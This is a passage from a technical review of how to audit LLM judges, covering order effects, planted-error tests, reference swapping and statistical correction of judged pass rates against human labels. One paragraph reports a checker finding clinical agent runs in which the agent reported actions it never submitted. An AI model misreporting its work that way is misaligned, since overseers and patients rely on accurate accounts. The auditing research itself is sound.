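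Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 and an order effect above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of any judge, 0.992, and the largest order effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and an order effect of 0.125. Norman and colleagues therefore advise checking the order effect of any judge with a reliability above 0.95 before calling it reliable.

The order-effect figures need careful interpretation. If a judge must name a winner, the order-effect summary can be at most half the share of verdicts that change after a swap. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so its summary could be at most about 0.095, but the published value is twice that. Ties or a different way of counting must have affected the published value.

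The conclusion about Qwen 3 8B holds without it. Single runs matched the item's majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so two runs in the same order disagreed on at most about 1% of items. Noise therefore explains at most about one percentage point of the 18.9%, and the order explains the rest.

A similar calculation helps with judges whose summary is close to zero. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013 but changed 13.7% of its verdicts after a swap, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.020 but changed 18.1%. Both judged each item three times, and for each judge 5.7% of runs differed from the majority. When three runs split two to one, one run in three differs from the majority but two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the repeat disagreement is about twice 5.7%, or 11%. Noise could therefore explain most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes, but it leaves about 7 points of MiniMax-M2.7's 18.1%, an order effect that barely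 shows in its summary.

Judges often change more of their verdicts after a swap when the items are harder. The average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose labels are based on objective correctness. The share rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A low share on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that the share will be low on hard ones.

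### Splitting false preferences into parts

When two answers are equally good, any choice of a winner is a false preference. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders. They split the share of calls that named a winner into three parts:

$$\text{false preferences} = \text{stable content} + \text{slot} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{one-sided}.$$

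"Stable content" is the share of pairs in which the same answer won in both orders, and "slot" is the share in which the same slot won in both orders. In a one-sided pair, the judge named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. One of the two calls is a false preference, hence the factor of one half.

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One-sided | Tie twice | False preferences |
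|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same total but need different fixes. Llama nearly always chose the same position in both orders, so combining the orders would turn 58 of its 60 results into ties. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs, and swapping does not remove those preferences. They may reflect surface features or a real difference in quality, because nobody independently confirmed that the answers were equally good. Qwen2.5-32B called a tie in both orders for 34 pairs. In 21 of the other 26, it named a winner in only one order, which suggests that it was close to calling a tie on those too.

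### Errors that both tests miss

Neither repeating the judgement nor swapping the order can detect an error that depends only on the content of the answers and is the same on every run. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict on every run and picks the same answer in both orders, so it passes both tests perfectly, however many items the auditor uses. A judge that always calls a tie also passes both.

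Such errors can be large. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge named a winner. When the researchers held all summaries to about 10% of the article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Part of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more information, but a swap test cannot show whether it was.

Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. Averaged over both positions, Markdown's share of verdicts exceeded plain prose's by 10 to 76 percentage points, depending on the judge. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

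Pointwise judging has no second answer to swap, so only repetition can be tested, and the result can be uninformative. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice. No score changed, which gave a reliability of 1.000, but a judge that could not assess quality could have produced the same figure.

Comparing the judge's explanations across runs, as well as its verdicts, can reveal inconsistency that the verdicts alone don't show. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges repeatedly check whether personnel documents followed written instructions. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But on some instructions that involved counting words, the most common explanation appeared in only about 19% of runs, because the judge's count varied between runs. Shergadwala recommends using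 ordinary code for such checks.

### What averaging the two orders repairs

Many evaluators run both orders and average the results. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple model of what this achieves. A judge compares a candidate with a fixed reference answer on a scale from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If *q* is its preference for the candidate and *s* its preference for the first slot, then

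$$v_{\text{candidate first}} = q + s, \qquad v_{\text{candidate second}} = -q + s.$$

Half the difference between the two verdicts is *q*, which excludes the slot preference *s*. For the judge DeepSeek, *q* was −0.52 and *s* was −0.33, so the reference answer led by 0.85 when it came second and by only 0.19 when it came first. Averaging the two leads removes the effect of order and gives 0.52.

Averaging the two orders removes the order effect completely only if position shifts the verdict by the same amount in both. It can't do so near the ends of the scale, because a verdict of +2 can't go any higher. Probabilities have the same limit. Suppose a judge would pick the better answer 95% of the time without an order effect, but picks it 100% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 80%, so the better answer still wins, but by a smaller margin than it would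 without the order effect.

Averaging over the two orders also hides whether the judge compared the answers at all. If it always picks the first answer, each answer wins half the time, the same result as if it had compared them and found them equal. Showing each pair once, in a random order, halves the number of calls and gives the same expected win rate, but the auditor can then no longer separate the order effect from noise on single items.

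Some evaluators record a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. Those labels include ties, so a recorded tie can match them. On a benchmark where one answer is always better, every such tie is an error.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs is more misleading than averaging the two orders. Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge picks system X in both orders 40 times, picks system Y in both orders 20 times, and picks whichever answer is in the same position in the other 40. Averaging gives X a win rate of 60%. Dropping the 40 inconsistent pairs raises it to 67% without adding any information about either system.

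The pairs that remain can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. Zarei and colleagues checked whether judges ever preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries in which the judge had named a consistent winner for every pair. In the worst cases, though, only 117 to 161 of the 800 sets had a consistent winner for every pair.

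Changing the judge's prompt can reduce order effects. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "equal" and made them assess each criterion separately after a reflection step, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. That figure measures consistency, not agreement with people, and some of the improvement may come from judges calling more ties. An evaluator who averages the two orders should therefore also report how many pairs had the same winner in both orders, how many had the same slot chosen in both, how many tied in one order and how many tied in both.

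## Tests whose right answer is known in advance

Repeating a comparison and swapping the order of the answers both miss some errors, such as a fixed preference for longer answers. To catch these, the auditor needs items whose right verdict is already known, and the easiest way to get them is to build them. Two copies of the same answer should tie, a change of layout should not affect a verdict on correctness, and an error planted in a sound answer should lower its grade.

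### Identical answers

A test with identical answers needs answers that contain real text. When Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary identical answers, it called a tie in all 40 comparisons. When both answers were empty or contained only spaces, it named a winner in all 80. Pooling the ordinary, empty and spaces-only groups gives an error rate of 67%, which mostly reflects how the judge handles blank input.

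A judge can score perfectly on copies by calling too many ties, so Usami and colleagues also required judges to pick the better of two different answers. They used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that marks some answers as better than others. A judge passes the duplicate gate if it makes few enough errors on copies to rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. It passes the usefulness gate if it picks the better answer often enough to show, at the same confidence, a success rate of at least 75%, with ties counted as misses.

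| Judge and wording | Winner named between copies | Better answer chosen (lower bound) | Gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% (77.9%) | none |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% (53.9%) | usefulness |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% (83.3%) | none |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% (74.5%) | usefulness |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% (85.3%) | duplicate |
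| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% (82.4%) | none |

With the strict wording, Qwen3.6-35B missed the usefulness gate by half a percentage point, too little to matter much. Qwen2.5-32B missed it by far more. In 204 comparisons, the strict wording cut Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16 but raised its ties from 1 to 67.

With the neutral wording, gpt-oss-120b was good at finding the better answer but twice named a winner between two copies of the same answer. Two errors in 102 pairs are compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.0%, just over the 5% limit. This doesn't prove a defect, because there were too few pairs to tell whether the true rate is above the limit. The same two errors in 125 pairs would have brought the upper bound under 5%.

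A judge can pass both gates on average and still have a serious weakness. In a larger run with 485 new questions, a version of Qwen3.5-35B made no errors on copies and passed both gates under both wordings. With the strict wording, it chose the better answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%). But on questions that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%), compared with 88% on all the others. For anyone who wants a judge for instruction-following, the score on that subset is a better guide than the average.

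### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Edits let the auditor test a judge on realistic text and still know which way the verdict should go. Chen and colleagues score a judge separately on their two conditions for validity. Invariance, *S*, is how often it keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and responsiveness, *R*, is how often it changes its verdict after a harmful one. (Their own name for *R* is construct sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with the sensitivity computed from a two-by-two table.)

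A judge with a very sensitive threshold changes its verdict more often after every kind of edit. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319, but the seven judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, 0.561, which means it missed 44% of the harmful edits. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after 9% of harmful edits and 2% of harmless ones.

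Each harmful edit made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence, either by extending it to more cases (a scope edit) or by making it sound more certain about the same cases (a strength edit).

| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
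| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Delete the conditions of the result | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Delete a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Change the register | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the format | Harmless | 2.9% |

On average, the judges responded to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven responded more often to scope edits, although for one the gap was only 0.3 points. Sentence length does not explain the gap, because scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence and the judges graded longer sentences slightly more favourably, which would have made scope edits harder to catch. The response rates for the two types overlap, since the judges noticed deleted conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. An auditor should therefore report each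 kind of edit separately. A test made only of stronger quantifiers would make these judges look twice as responsive as a test made only of deleted hedges.

In a combined score, such as the weighted average *λS* + (1 − *λ*)*R*, a high value of *S* or *R* can make up for a useless value of the other, because neither limits the other. A judge that never changes its verdict scores *λ*, and one that changes it after every edit scores 1 − *λ*. If the pass mark is below the larger weight, at least one of these judges passes, though both ignore the content. With equal weights, the judge that never changes its verdict scores 0.50, only slightly less than Llama 4 Scout's 0.54.

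Chen and colleagues conclude that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. That is stronger than their algebra supports. Consider the difference

$$R - (1 - S),$$

which measures how much more often the verdict changes after a harmful edit than after a harmless one. It is zero for both of these broken judges, and also for a judge that tosses a coin. For the seven real judges it averages 0.319 − 0.055 = 0.264. However, it gives the same result for a judge with *S* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.35 as for one with the two values exchanged. The first judge misses most errors and the second reacts to almost any rewording, so an auditor still needs both numbers to know what to repair.

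An auditor can also edit the judge's instructions without changing the output being judged. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes one such test, which checks whether a safety judge's verdicts stay the same when the text of the policy it applies changes.

### What ten items can establish

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from researchers at the RAND Corporation that runs several of these tests. A language model rewrites answers from a benchmark, and the tool checks whether the judge gives each new version the expected grade. One test inverts an answer so that it breaks the rubric. Others change the spacing or indentation, or paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer, and one resubmits it unchanged.

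The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, with about ten items per test on three of them. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse and national security, the judges gave the expected grade to between 3 and 7 of 10 inverted answers. Even with so few items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 3 suggests that it probably misgrades at least a third of such answers, because the score's 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. That interval overlaps the one for 7 out of 10, which runs from 35% to 93%, so the test does not establish which judge is better.

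Good results are even less informative. A judge that misses 10% of inverted answers has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. Ten items are therefore enough to expose a gross failure but too few to certify a judge. Dev and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick tended to be the most reliable judge at a fraction of the cost of the others, but confirming this ranking would require a larger test. On the fourth benchmark, which used 16 agent transcripts with planted violations, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five and each of the other judges missed two, a difference of three transcripts.

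The tool also compares the judge's grade with the expected grade rather than with the judge's own grade before the edit, and a larger sample would not fix this problem. Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the format does more damage than changing the wording. On PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6, the average scores on the three layout tests were 35%, 40% and 53%. But the average was only 38% when the essays were resubmitted unedited, so the layout can't explain most of the failures. Grading each item before and after the edit would separate a reaction to layout from an ordinary grading error.

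### Planted errors and false alarms

A judge that flags everything catches every planted error, so tests with planted errors also need correct runs for comparison. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct runs in which an agent had looked up results or placed orders in simulated hospital records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold change in dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges read the faulty and correct runs separately. The main statistic was Mohammadi's paired discrimination, Δ.

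As in Mohammadi's study, judges that read only the task and the final answer could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. Their Δ was −0.01, even though they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges were told to check each step, their Δ on the same faults was 0.46 if they could see the agent's tool calls and 0.81 if they could also see the hospital system's responses. Seeing those responses also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

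Even with the full run, judges flagged 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, but their Δ on such missing steps was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions. Reporting only the 95% would have hidden these false alarms.

The hardest fault was a misreported clinical value, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that passed runs with this fault, and in nine of them the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record. In those nine cases, the judge had identified the error but applied a standard that allowed it, so more evidence would not help. Adding the agent's reasoning to the input lowered Δ for this fault by 0.18.

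Judges that list problems can inflate their catch rate in another way. Software engineers have long checked their tests by planting bugs, a method called mutation testing. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to judges of class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system and how they relate. The researchers made 547 faulty diagrams with 11 kinds of defect. Six combinations of model and prompt caught an average of 82.4% of the defects.

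GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex caught almost the same share of planted defects, 86.6% and 87.1%. But when people checked the judges' complaints about unaltered diagrams, they upheld 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's and 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's. A judge that lists more problems is more likely to include one that matches the planted defect. Across the six configurations, the catch rate and the share of complaints upheld correlated at 0.62, but with only six points, two unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly almost one time in five.

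*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a stricter scoring rule. A judge reads a step with a planted defect and, separately, the same step without it. The defect counts as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and accepts the original.

Placing errors in different parts of a solution can show which parts a judge checks. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupts the reasoning and the final answer of mathematical solutions separately. One version changes a number in the middle of the solution and leaves the final answer correct. The number chosen appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the judge can't find the error by looking only at those. A judge that accepts this version but rejects a wrong final answer is probably grading only the answer.

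Insensitivity can also come from the rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in answers to questions from three benchmarks that grade with rubrics. On each benchmark, the original and damaged answers most often tied. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged. On HealthBench, which separated the original and damaged answers best, the original scored higher in only 60% of pairs, with each tie counted as half.

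Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact altered by the error. In a separate experiment with difficult medical errors, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Vaguer rubrics left more of the judgment to the grading model, so its capability mattered more.

### Swapping the reference answer

A judge that receives a reference answer may already know the answer to the question, so high accuracy does not show that it used the reference. To test whether judges use the reference, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The judge was supposed to accept the candidate that matched the reference it was given and reject the other.

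The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random false references cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and the judges' accuracy did fall most on candidates that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell to 49.3%, and the reasoning version fell to 85.2%.

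When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow a reference, but often did not when it contradicted what they had learned in training. More direct instructions helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 points to 34, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

This is a defect if the judge is meant to measure agreement with the reference rather than truth. A random false reference can be absurd, such as the name of someone who never played football in reply to a question about a goalkeeper, and a judge of truth would be right to reject it. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ when the false references were more plausible. The problem matters in practice when a benchmark corrects a widely believed answer or deliberately uses counterfactual ones. The effect was small for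 facts that change quickly, probably because the judges had weaker priors about them.

### Who decides that an edit changed the right answer

All these tests depend on the edit having the intended effect. If some "harmful" edits are harmless, a good judge will leave its verdict unchanged, and the auditor will wrongly call the judge insensitive. Asking another language model to check the edits is risky, because it may make the same mistakes as the judge.

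Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third to judge them, but had people decide each edit's effect. Three annotators compared each original sentence with its edited version without knowing which was which. They confirmed the intended effect for 246 of 288 harmful edits but only 96 of 190 harmless ones.

Most of the rejected harmless edits had made the text longer. The model that wrote them kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Three revisions of its prompt failed to stop this. A program that screened for a fixed list of phrases worked better, and the share of padded sentences that annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67% to 11%.

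The annotators still disagreed about added descriptions. One thought they changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. Their *S* of 0.945 doesn't cover a preference for length, one of the best-known surface preferences, so a judge that favours long answers could still score well on it.

Experts also disagree about which errors matter. Farrow and colleagues had two clinical reviewers assess each of 117 answers with a planted error. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the answers. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence, and agreement on the rest was 84%. Disagreement among experts can't explain the rubrics' failure, because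 dosage errors were among those the rubrics detected least well even though the reviewers strongly agreed on them.

Without a human check, the supposed right answer to a test case can be wrong. In the RAND experiment, reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that a model had edited to break the rubric, mainly because the model's safety training had interfered with the edits. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases from their pilot runs and found 10 in which the "defect" did little harm. They kept these cases, which may have lowered the scores of good judges.

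For some items, a computer can prove which answer is right. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a reference solution, an equivalent solution written differently and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in total, to confirm which were equivalent. Three judges called a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs in both orders, and all three passed the usefulness gate with the faulty programs. Testing every input gives far stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, but it works only for simple programs with a limited set of inputs, and judges that succeed on these may not do as well on essays or medical advice.

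### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A valid planted error may still be unlike the errors that AI systems make. Auditors usually plant one error at a time so that the result is easy to interpret. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, each planted error is an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship or a claim without its hedges. A real answer, however, may contain several errors that depend on each other.

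The mix of defects in the test also affects the result. Delcourt and colleagues' judges caught about 97% of defects that added something from an unrelated domain, but only about 69% of those that removed a class, an attribute or a relationship. An auditor could get either figure from the same judges by choosing which defects to include, so the mix should reflect the defects that occur in practice.

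In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker examined 1,260 unedited agent runs and most often found missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. Judges had more trouble with missing steps than with wrong patients, doses, units or codes, for which Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93. These easier faults count for much of the overall Δ of 0.75, so it may overstate how well the judges would handle real runs. *EngTrace* provides more direct evidence from errors that nobody planted. Each of its three judges accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it read in the responses of all but one model.

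Planted errors are also far more common in a test than real errors are in use. Ghafouri's test had more than twice as many faulty runs as correct ones. If only 1% of runs were faulty, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, and if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. An auditor can calculate this share from the judge's measured detection and false-alarm rates and an estimate of how often real faults occur.

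No such correction exists for kinds of error that nobody planted. Testing a judge on a thousand planted dosage errors does not show whether it would notice a fabricated citation. To find the missing kinds, someone has to read and label the systems' actual outputs.

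## Comparing the judge with human labels

The most direct test of a judge compares its verdicts with human labels on the outputs it is meant to grade. People label a sample, the judge grades the same sample, and the auditor counts the disagreements in each direction. This test costs far more than the earlier ones, and its result is only as reliable as the labels.

### Collecting the labels

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the judge will grade, with enough from each system and each type of task.
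2. Give the raters the same rubric as the judge, and tell them what to do with borderline cases.
3. Have several people label each output without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the name of the system.
4. Save every label before the raters discuss their disagreements.
5. Split the sample in two. Use the first part to revise the prompt or choose a cut-off, and use the second part once, to measure the finished judge.
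6. Compute sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for the whole test part and for each subset that matters.

The split in step 5 guards against mistaking a lucky score for real agreement with people. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on 100 outputs, and each prompt's true agreement with people is 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 87% on that sample but about 80% on new outputs.

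Labelling is slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that an annotator covered 10 to 15 customer-service conversations in a working day. At that rate, one annotator would need 16 to 24 working days to label the study's 242 conversations. The study used three annotators.

Several raters are necessary because even experts disagree. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three annotators marked each of 1,200 answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They were unanimous on only 54% of the answers, although the finance questions were written to have unambiguous answers. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect". That is reasonable, but the agreement rates then cover only the clearer cases, and a judge in use has to grade the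 unclear ones too. An auditor should report how many items the raters could not settle.

### Error rates for each class and subset

Overall agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. Suppose half of the outputs are good. A lenient judge passes 95% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones, while a harsh judge passes 65% and 5%. Both agree with the human labels 80% of the time and have a Youden index of 0.60, but the lenient judge reports a pass rate of 65% and the harsh one reports 35%. The difference is visible in their sensitivity (95% for the lenient judge, 65% for the harsh one) and specificity (65% and 95%).

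Only human labels can reliably show that a judge is too lenient. A lenient judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly, ignore the order of the answers and react to every large planted error. The people who use the evaluation should decide how strict the judge must be, so a test of strictness needs their labels on real outputs, including borderline ones. If the judge gives graded scores, the auditor can often correct the leniency by adjusting the pass mark on one part of the labelled sample and checking the result on the other.

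Error rates can also differ widely between subsets. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on ten measures of a voice agent's performance. In telecom conversations with one set-up of the agent, the human average was 0.85 times GPT-4.1's for efficient use of turns and 5.5 times GPT-4.1's for safety around irreversible actions. In retail conversations, the human and GPT-4.1 averages for the same safety measure differed by a factor of only 1.4.

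Disagreement among the three annotators doesn't explain the telecom gap. Their averages for that safety measure ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, while GPT-4.1's works out at 0.18. The close match on turn efficiency is weaker evidence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when scores are averaged over many conversations. The human scores also needed checking, since one annotator's average "safety recall" in another set-up was 1.043, and recall is a share that can't exceed 1.

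### Correcting the judged pass rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true pass rate from the judged one. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for the judged pass rate *q*:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}.$$

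Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The Youden index *J* is 0.70, and the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.70} = 0.714.$$

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. It fails 10% of the good outputs, which lowers the pass rate by 7.1 points, and passes 20% of the bad ones, which raises it by 5.7 points. But if the same judge passes 30% of another system's outputs, the errors don't cancel, and the corrected pass rate is only 14%. This judge overstates true pass rates below 67% and understates those above it.

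The formula can also give rates below 0 or above 1, which are impossible. A judged rate of 0.95 would give 1.07, because a judge with these error rates passes at most 90% of outputs even when all are good. A result slightly outside the possible range may be due to chance, but one far outside it suggests that the error rates don't apply to the outputs being graded. This can happen when an evaluator reuses a correction on another system.

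### How wide the interval should be

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, so the corrected rate is less certain than the judged one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that accounts for this. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat{p})^2\, Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat{p}^2\, Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

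where *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs with human labels. The first term in the brackets comes from the judged outputs and the other two from the labels. The published interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count and shifts the centre slightly, which makes it more accurate when labels are scarce.

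With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels in each class, the 95% interval for the example above runs from 0.64 to 0.80. If we ignored the judge's errors, it would run from 0.67 to 0.73. Judging more outputs narrows the interval only up to a point. Even with unlimited judged outputs, reducing the total width to 0.10 would take about 370 labels, split evenly between good and bad.

Because the variance formula divides by *J*², the corrected estimate is much less precise when the judge is weak. The next table shows the margin of error calculated from that formula, in percentage points either side of the estimate. It assumes 1,000 judged outputs, a true pass rate of 70%, equal sensitivity and specificity, and labels on a random sample.

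| Youden index | 50 labels | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±7.4 | ±4.6 | ±3.5 |
| 0.7 | ±14.8 | ±8.2 | ±5.3 |
| 0.5 | ±24.8 | ±13.5 | ±8.1 |
| 0.2 | ±69.6 | ±37.3 | ±21.7 |
| Human labels alone | ±12.7 | ±6.4 | ±2.8 |

The bottom row uses only the human labels and gives the share of labelled outputs that people called good. With 200 labels, this estimate beats the Rogan–Gladen correction for every judge in the table except the best one. An evaluator with a mediocre judge could therefore do better by ignoring its verdicts.

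Prediction-powered inference can use those verdicts without losing precision. It starts from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. A tuned version, PPI++, also weights the judge's verdicts, with a weight that shrinks towards zero if they carry little information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample. By their formulas, PPI++ with 200 labels would have a margin of ±5.0 points for the judge with a Youden index of 0.7. For the judge with an index of 0.2, the margin would be ±6.3 points, almost the same as using the labels alone.

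The Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage of staying accurate when the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the evaluation, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and 50% of the labelled outputs are good, compared with 70% of the outputs in the evaluation. The judge's errors cancel out on the labelled sample, so untuned prediction-powered inference would leave the judged rate of 64% unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true 70%. PPI++ is preferable when the labelled sample is random, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer when the sample's mix was deliberately made different from the evaluation's.

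### Agreement and kappa

Many validation studies report only how often the judge matches the human label. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. For all 21 judges they tested, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement.

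The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so an agreement of 0.849 implies a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. MT-Bench also allows ties, and three equally common labels would reduce chance agreement to 0.33 and raise kappa to 0.77. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which requires very unbalanced labels, such as one label on 81% of the items.

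A more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different items. Norman and colleagues' agreement rate leaves out every item that people called a tie, but they describe kappa as a comparison with the whole set of human labels. If people called 15% of the items ties and split the rest evenly, and the judge always named a winner, its agreement without ties could still be 84.9%, but it would match only 72% of all the labels. Chance agreement would be 0.425 and kappa would be 0.52, close to the published figure. The real share of ties may differ, but leaving ties out of one statistic could account for much of the gap.

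The results on RewardBench, where exactly one of the two answers is correct, fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898, close to the 0.912 expected at that level of agreement if both labels are equally common. An auditor should therefore compute agreement and kappa on the same items, state how they counted ties, and publish the full table of verdicts against labels so that others can check the results.

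The ranking of judges by kappa also changes between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. A good result on a public benchmark therefore can't replace labels on the evaluation's own outputs.

### Rare defects

When most outputs are sound, a judge can miss most of the defects and still agree with human labels at a high rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch, people who read the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects,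 and the gate had flagged nothing.

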